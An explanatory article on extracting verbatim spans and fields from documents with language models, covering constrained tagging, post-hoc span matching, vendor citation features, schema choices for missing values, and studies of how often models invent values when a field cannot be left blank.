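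The trie works with bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain letter takes one byte, but a euro sign takes three, and a token may contain only some of those three. The software lets the model copy such tokens but never place a tag inside a character. It does allow tags inside words. This matters for translation errors, 22% of which begin or end inside a word, often because only the word's ending is wrong.

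When a source contains the character `<`, the software treats it as text and doesn't allow a new tag directly before it, so a span can't start there. This affected only two of about 19,200 spans in the test data.

Like CRANE, constrained tagging lets the model reason without constraints and applies the mask only to the answer. The guarantee depends on the model finishing both its reasoning and its answer. If it runs out of tokens while still reasoning, it never produces an answer to constrain.

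### How many spans each method loses

Štulc and Drchal tested six open models on six datasets. Two datasets covered names, and the others covered toxic comments, legal passages with questions, translation errors and grammatical errors. They compared constrained tagging with the same prompt without the mask, and with a prompt for a JSON list. Each item in the list had the span, its label and a short context, usually four to eight words, copied from the source. A program used the context to locate the span. They also tested a version in which the XGrammar engine enforced the JSON schema and the list of labels.

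| Method | Spans that the program couldn't find | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 8.53% | 0.54% |
| JSON with enforced schema | 9.22% | 0.01% |
| Tagging without the mask | Not applicable | 34.61% |
| Constrained tagging | 0% | 0.01% |

This is the most direct evidence on whether exact quotations need explicit constraints. Enforcing the schema nearly eliminated unusable outputs, but only a constraint based on the source reduced the number of spans that could not be found in it. The small difference between 8.53% and 9.22% isn't meaningful, because the researchers ran the enforced schema with only two models, both without reasoning.

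The figures probably overstate how often the models misquoted the span itself. The program searched for each span's context, so it failed to find a correctly copied name if the model had changed a neighbouring word. The legal passages had the highest rate of unfound spans, at 22.4%. The models were also open, with at most 117 billion parameters. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, the best commercial models quoted almost perfectly with only a prompt, so a department using one of them would have fewer unfound spans to prevent.

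Without the mask, tagging failed in about a third of all outputs because the scoring rejected an entire output, including all its spans, if the tagged text differed from the source by a single character.

Constrained tagging failed in 56 of 255,312 outputs, or 0.022%. In each case, the model either never finished its reasoning or ran out of tokens while copying, and none of the failures was a copying error. Long inputs failed much more often. The researchers had joined 64 sentences into one input for roughly 2,400 of the outputs, and 46 of these failed, a rate of about 2%. The other ten failures were among the 252,930 outputs for single texts. A department with long contracts would have to split them or allow many more tokens.

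### Why a verbatim span can still be wrong

Constrained tagging never lost a span, but prompting for JSON was more accurate on four of the six datasets. The table shows average F1 scores for three models, each with two reasoning settings.

| Dataset | JSON requested in the prompt | Constrained tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Names in English news | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Names in twelve languages | 84.0% | 66.5% |
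| Toxic comments | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| Legal passages | 33.4% | 34.4% |
| Translation errors | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| Grammar errors | 37.6% | 24.7% |

The smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, accounts for much of the gap. On the legal passages, it scored 38.6% with JSON and 11.2% with constrained tagging, both without reasoning. When it tagged without the mask, it usually stopped after about 32 tokens instead of copying the whole passage. With the mask, it copied to the end but still placed the tags poorly. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model, did better with constrained tagging on the same passages, scoring 41.8% compared with 17.4% for JSON.

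Constrained tagging produced longer spans on every dataset. On the legal passages, correct answers averaged 63 characters, compared with 138 for the spans from constrained tagging and 35 for those from the JSON prompt. About 67% of the tagged spans didn't overlap a correct answer, compared with 45% for JSON. Half of the questions had no answer in the passage, so the models had many opportunities to mark a span when there was nothing to mark.

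Štulc and Drchal think this happens because a model that copies the whole text has to decide at every possible span whether to open a tag, and it opens too many. Opening more tags also means missing fewer correct spans. Constrained tagging missed 31.5% of the correct legal answers, compared with 39.1% for the JSON prompt. They recommend their method for proposing spans to a human annotator, who can quickly reject the extra ones. The method is less suitable for a program that writes every span straight into a database.

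The labels can also be wrong. In the English news texts, constrained tagging labelled 31.7% of organisations as locations even when it had marked exactly the right words. Similarly, a model reading a contract could copy the customer's name perfectly but label it as the supplier. A mask that compares the output with the source cannot detect this mistake, because both names are in the contract.

Even a correct quotation may not justify what the model concludes from it. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, 40 of Claude Opus 5's claims made a recommendation sound stronger than the quotation did, as when "should" becomes "must". The same error with a contract would be to quote "Baker - Lowe Ltd. may subcontract" accurately but record an obligation to subcontract.

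The mask takes almost no time. The models generated 19.5 tokens per second with it and 19.4 without. But copying the whole source can take many tokens. Without reasoning, constrained tagging needed 3.6 times as many tokens as the JSON prompt on the legal passages. With reasoning, the ratio fell to 1.3, since most tokens in both methods then came before the answer.

### Finding the span afterwards

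Where a vendor withholds the token scores that a mask needs, a program can instead try to locate each span after the model has finished, and this may work nearly as well. The evidence comes from Gemma 4 31B on the learners' essays, where two teams tested tagging with different prompts:

| How the software handled copying errors | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Štulc and Drchal, no mask, imperfect copies rejected | 36.3% |
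| Štulc and Drchal, constrained tagging | 50.7% |
| Semin and colleagues, no mask, spans located afterwards | 52.9% |

In Semin and colleagues' version, the program estimated where each tagged span should be in the source. If the text there didn't match the span, it searched the rest of the source and chose the nearest exact match. This recovered correct spans from outputs that had copying errors elsewhere. The different prompts may explain some of the results, but the comparison suggests that much of the mask's benefit was available without it.

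For the supplier's name, a program can start with an exact search. If that fails, it can remove the spaces from both texts and search again, keeping a record of each character's original position. "Baker-Lowe Ltd." then matches the contract. The program should save the contract's wording, with its odd spacing, because saving the model's version would leave the error in the database.

A fuzzy search goes further and accepts the most similar passage above some threshold. In *PersianAnonymizer* (2026), a language model marked personal details in Persian messages. When a marked phrase wasn't in the message, the program accepted a passage that was at least 60% similar. Fewer than 5% of annotations needed this step, and the program located over 99% of all annotations. Most of the rest were fragments in other scripts, such as English or Chinese words, that the model had inserted.

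A high recovery rate doesn't show that the program recovered the right passages. At a threshold of 60%, an invented "Baker Street Ltd." would pass as "Baker - Lowe Ltd.", because the two names are about 71% similar by a common measure. A higher threshold would prevent this but would still accept the wrong delivery date, "30 November 2026". The program should therefore correct the date by saving the source's wording instead of the model's.

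If the extracted text appears more than once in the source, the model must also indicate which occurrence it extracted. It can give an occurrence number or copy a few neighbouring words, such as "may subcontract". Copying more words identifies the place more reliably but gives the model more text to miscopy. A sensible program would therefore search for the span first and use the neighbouring words only if the span occurs more than once.

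Developers can also avoid having the model copy text by asking it for positions in a numbered source. An enforced schema can require two whole numbers, which a program then uses to cut the span out of the contract. As long as the numbers fall within the text, every span is verbatim, and the developer doesn't need token scores. GPT-5-mini's results with numbered words suggest that this can be competitive with matching. However, a wrong number can produce a verbatim but irrelevant passage, and searching the source won't detect the error.

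### Vendors' citation features

Some vendors offer software that links answers to their source. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the company's software divides a document into sentences, and the model answers in ordinary text with references to one or more of those sentences. The software turns these references into the quoted text and its location, so the model doesn't use output tokens on the quotation. The location is a range of characters for plain text but only a range of pages for PDFs, and scanned PDFs without readable text don't work.

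For the supplier in the contract, the result might look like this in simplified form:

```json
{"text": "Baker-Lowe Ltd.",
 "citations": [
   {"cited_text": "Baker - Lowe Ltd. shall deliver 1,200 units by 3 November 2026. ",
    "start_char_index": 0,
    "end_char_index": 64}]}
```

The citation is exact, but the model has tidied the name in its answer, so the department would have to search the cited sentence for the right wording. Developers who want shorter citations can divide the document themselves, for example into clauses or table rows, and the software will cite those pieces instead of sentences.

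Anthropic's service returns an error if a developer turns on both citations and schema enforcement, because citations have to appear between pieces of the answer and the schema doesn't allow that. A prompt that asks only for JSON doesn't produce an error, but Anthropic warns that the answer may have few citations or none.

Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field instead, such as "supplier: Baker - Lowe Ltd.", with a citation for each line. A program splits every line at the first colon and builds the record. Without schema enforcement, the model may leave out a field, add a closing remark or write "1,200 units" where the database needs an integer. The service doesn't guarantee that every field has a value or a citation, so the program has to check for both.

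A department that needs both an enforced schema and citations could send a separate request for each and compare the values. Or it could keep the schema and add a field for a supporting quotation next to each value. That takes only one request, but the model has to copy the quotation itself, so the department's own program must check that the quotation appears in the contract.

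## Fields the source does not answer

The supply contract doesn't mention penalties for late delivery, so the model has no text to copy or cite for that field. The correct answer is a blank, but some schemas don't allow one.

Suppose the model has written `"late_penalty": ` and gives `null` a probability of 0.9 and an opening quotation mark 0.1. The contract schema allows both, so a mask leaves these probabilities as they are. If the field must be a string, the mask blocks `null`, and the probability of the quotation mark rises to 1. The model then has to write a string, which may be "not stated" but may also be "2% per week", because many other contracts have a clause like that.

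### Four ways to define the field

| Definition of late_penalty | Possible outputs | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Required string | "not stated", "N/A", "", "2% per week" | Fabrication |
| Required, but string or null | null or any string | Omission, because null is always valid; fabrication is still possible |
| Optional string | No such field, or any string | Omission that looks like an oversight |
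| Choice of "percentage", "fixed sum", "other" or "not stated" | Exactly one of the four | Omission if the model overuses "not stated"; fabrication if it avoids it |

If a field requires a string, the model can report a missing value in many ways. A program that looks for "not stated" will miss "N/A", and "none" in a penalty field could also mean that the contract rules out penalties. A required number is worse, because 0 looks like real data and the field has no room for an explanation.

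Optional and nullable fields also differ. According to *optional vs null*, a guide from dottxt, the company behind Outlines, null means the answer is unknown, while a missing field may mean nobody asked the question. If the model leaves out the late penalty, the department can't tell whether the contract doesn't specify one or the model skipped the field. Dottxt's *optional fields* warns that making every field required forces the model to invent missing values, but that is true only if the required fields can't be null.

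A choice list works for the type of penalty but not for its amount. The list needs a "not stated" option for when the source doesn't give the type, and an "other" option so the model doesn't have to put an unusual penalty under the wrong label.

### Tests with the answer removed

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested how output format alone affects how often models invent an answer. Thirteen models were given a social media post with its like and reply counts, but not the text of the replies, and were asked how people had reacted. They answered in prose, in JSON with an option for insufficient evidence, and in JSON without one. The prompt described the JSON format, but no mask enforced it. The table gives the share of answers with invented content for six of the models.

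| Model | Prose | JSON with blank option | JSON without blank option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it explained the problem in prose instead of using the format. Opus usually did the same. A parser would reject these answers, but no false data would reach the database.

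Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent information. The results for GPT-5.5 support this far more clearly than those for any other model. Eight of the nine open models already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form could hardly increase their rate of invention.

An explicit instruction not to infer the mood didn't reliably help. When the format had no blank option, GPT-5.5 and three open models invented reactions as often with the instruction as without it. Phi-4's rate of invented reactions fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, even though the format didn't allow it. This part of the test had only ten trials per model.

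Usman's other test is closer to extraction. Four commercial models received 20 support tickets, once with a transcript of the customer's call and once without. With the transcript, every model filled in every field correctly. Without it, the Claude models invented nothing, but GPT-5.5, when given no blank option, chose a mood for the customer from a fixed list in all 20 cases. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field accepted any string, so it could write "no quote available". For the same reason, a required string for the late penalty is probably safer than a required choice list without "not stated".

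Allowing blanks doesn't ensure that a model uses them. Usman also ran five open models on the social media posts with a mask that permitted a blank in every field. In 200 outputs, the models never left the mood, the main themes or the sample reaction blank. They left the level of controversy blank 12 times, so the software could produce blanks.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found that enforcing a choice list can even reduce the use of a blank option. The task was to choose a software tool for a user's request from a list of ten, or "None" if no tool was suitable. Lee used 200 requests in two versions, one with the right tool in the list and one without. The table compares free answers with enforced choices for the English requests.

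| Model | Correct "None", free → enforced | Correct tool, free → enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.0% → 35.5% | 26.0% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 77.0% → 50.5% | 33.8% → 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.0% → 48.2% | 12.9% → 72.5% |

Most of the 4B model's gain in choosing tools came from cutting off its answer after one line rather than from the list. In Korean, the 1.7B model lost 24.5 points on "None", while the other two hardly changed.

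The mask may explain the losses. If it blocks the start of an answer such as "There is no suitable tool", the model can output only "None" or a tool name, and it will probably output a tool name if the tool names together are more probable than "None". In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that blocked probability predicted the loss only above about 0.48. A prompt that makes the model likely to write "None" should therefore reduce the losses.

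Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, had models look for ten blood-flow measurements in each of 1,342 Portuguese heart reports. Of the 13,420 fields, 86.4% had no value in the source. The researchers either asked for JSON with null for missing values or enforced a schema that allowed a number or null.

The published precision and recall imply that GPT-OSS 20B put a value in 2.1% of the fields the source did not answer when the prompt asked for JSON, and in 6.6% when the schema was enforced. The share of real measurements it left blank rose from 11.6% to 19.7%. Both kinds of error were more common with enforcement, even though null was always allowed. However, the prompt also changed when the schema was enforced, from a template with null already in every field to a list of field descriptions.

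None of these experiments compares all four schemas on the same documents or isolates the effect of an optional field. Usman changed only the format but mostly asked for judgments about mood, and models may guess more about mood than about the contents of a contract. Morgado and colleagues extracted real values but changed the prompt and the schema together. The closest evidence suggests that removing the option to leave a field blank can do great harm with a model such as GPT-5.5, but that adding it doesn't help models that rarely use it.

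### ChatExtract and its follow-up questions

Researchers were giving models a way to report missing data before the large vendors enforced schemas. *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models* (Polak and Morgan, 2023) described ChatExtract, a series of prompts for finding the properties of materials.

1. The model decides whether a sentence contains a value for the property. If it does, the program adds the paper's title and the preceding sentence.
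2. If the passage has only one value, the model gives the value, the unit and the material in separate answers. It may answer that any of them is missing.
3. If the passage has several values, the model puts them in a table. The program then asks yes-or-no questions about each entry, suggesting that it may be wrong. If the model answers no, the program discards the data.

Polak and Morgan tested the method on bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. The test used 100 sentences that contained 179 values, and 1,912 sentences that contained numbers but no bulk modulus.

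| GPT-4 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| With follow-up questions | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Without follow-up questions | 42.7% | 98.9% |

These figures imply that the follow-up questions removed about 220 false values and 20 correct ones. Nearly all the false values came from passages with no data on bulk modulus. The model had produced them even though the earlier prompts allowed it to say that data was missing.

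Newer models do much better on this benchmark. In *Material Database Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached 99.23% precision and 100% recall.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, ran a harder test with whole papers. They used five tools, including ChatExtract with three open models, to look for band gaps, an electrical property of materials, in 200 randomly chosen papers. Human readers found band gaps in 37 of them. At least one tool reported a band gap in 112 of the other 163. This count combines all the tools, so it isn't ChatExtract's own error rate, but it shows how false reports can accumulate when most documents lack the answer.

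### Scoring blanks

A scorer that treats a missing field as null can give a high score to a model that extracts nothing. In Morgado and colleagues' data, an empty record for every patient would score 86.4%. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* treats missing fields and nulls as equal, while Ferguson and colleagues distinguish them. Distinguishing them also helps a developer find the cause of an error. A wrong null suggests that the model overlooked the value, while a missing field may mean that it used the wrong key or skipped part of the schema.

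Some fields are blank for reasons unrelated to the document, for example because a server request failed. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026), a study of company sustainability data, distinguishes failed requests from answers such as "N/A" and from answers of the wrong type, such as text without a digit where the question asks for a number.

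The total number of blanks can also hide errors that cancel out. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), which checks whether papers on materials simulation report their settings, gives this formula for the number of blanks an extractor returns:

M = O + (1 − ρ)T − ((1 − π)/π)ρT

O is the number of fields that the sources leave blank, T is the number they answer, ρ is recall and π is precision. Suppose 1,000 of the department's 5,000 contracts have a late penalty, and precision and recall are both 0.9. The model misses 100 penalties and invents 100 in contracts that have none, so it returns the correct total of 4,000 blanks even though 200 records are wrong.

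It is therefore better to report two rates: the share of fields the source does not answer that the model filled in anyway, and the share of fields the source does answer that the model left blank. Which error is more common depends partly on the documents. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, a study of medical research reviews, found that missing data made up 83.4% of GPT-4o's errors on study outcomes and fabricated data only 4.5%. LlamaIndex describes invented values as the typical error on forms with many empty boxes.

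### What a required quotation changes

A developer can require a supporting quotation for every value. *BatteryLake* (2026) describes a system for collecting data on battery ageing in which the model must either give a verbatim passage that supports the value or report that the source doesn't state it. The quotation field must also allow null, because if it requires a string, a model that correctly leaves the penalty blank still has to quote something.

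If a program deletes every value whose quotation it can't find in the source, it removes some fabrications but also some correct values. Morgado and colleagues tested a simpler check that deleted every number that didn't occur in the report. With GPT-OSS and the enforced schema, the share of fields filled in when the report gave no value fell from 6.6% to 1.9%, while the share of real measurements left blank rose from 19.7% to 26.1%. But nearly all the new blanks replaced wrong numbers. The published figures imply that correct values fell only from about 1,256 to 1,251.

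Without enforcement, the same check brought almost no benefit, because most of the false values appeared somewhere in the report. It also deleted some correct values that the doctor had mistyped, such as ",93" for 0.93. A quotation check can keep such values if it requires the original ",93" in the quotation but allows 0.93 in the value field. Like any search of the source, it still doesn't establish whether the quotation supports the value.

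A quotation check also can't detect omissions, because a blank field has no quotation to check. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, therefore had two models extract the same 76 fields from satellite test records and compared their answers. If a quotation failed the check, the program asked the same model about that field again, which gave the model another chance to return a correct value.

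How strict the check should be depends on the cost of each error. Suppose a proposed value is correct with probability p, a false value costs F and a wrongly blank field costs B. Keeping the value has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and deleting it has an expected cost of pB. Keeping it is better when

p > F / (F + B)

If a false penalty costs the department nine times as much as a missed one, for example because it wrongly withholds money from a supplier, the department should keep only values that are more than 90% likely to be correct. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. The department can estimate how likely values are to be correct by hand-checking a sample of contracts, including some for which the model returned null.
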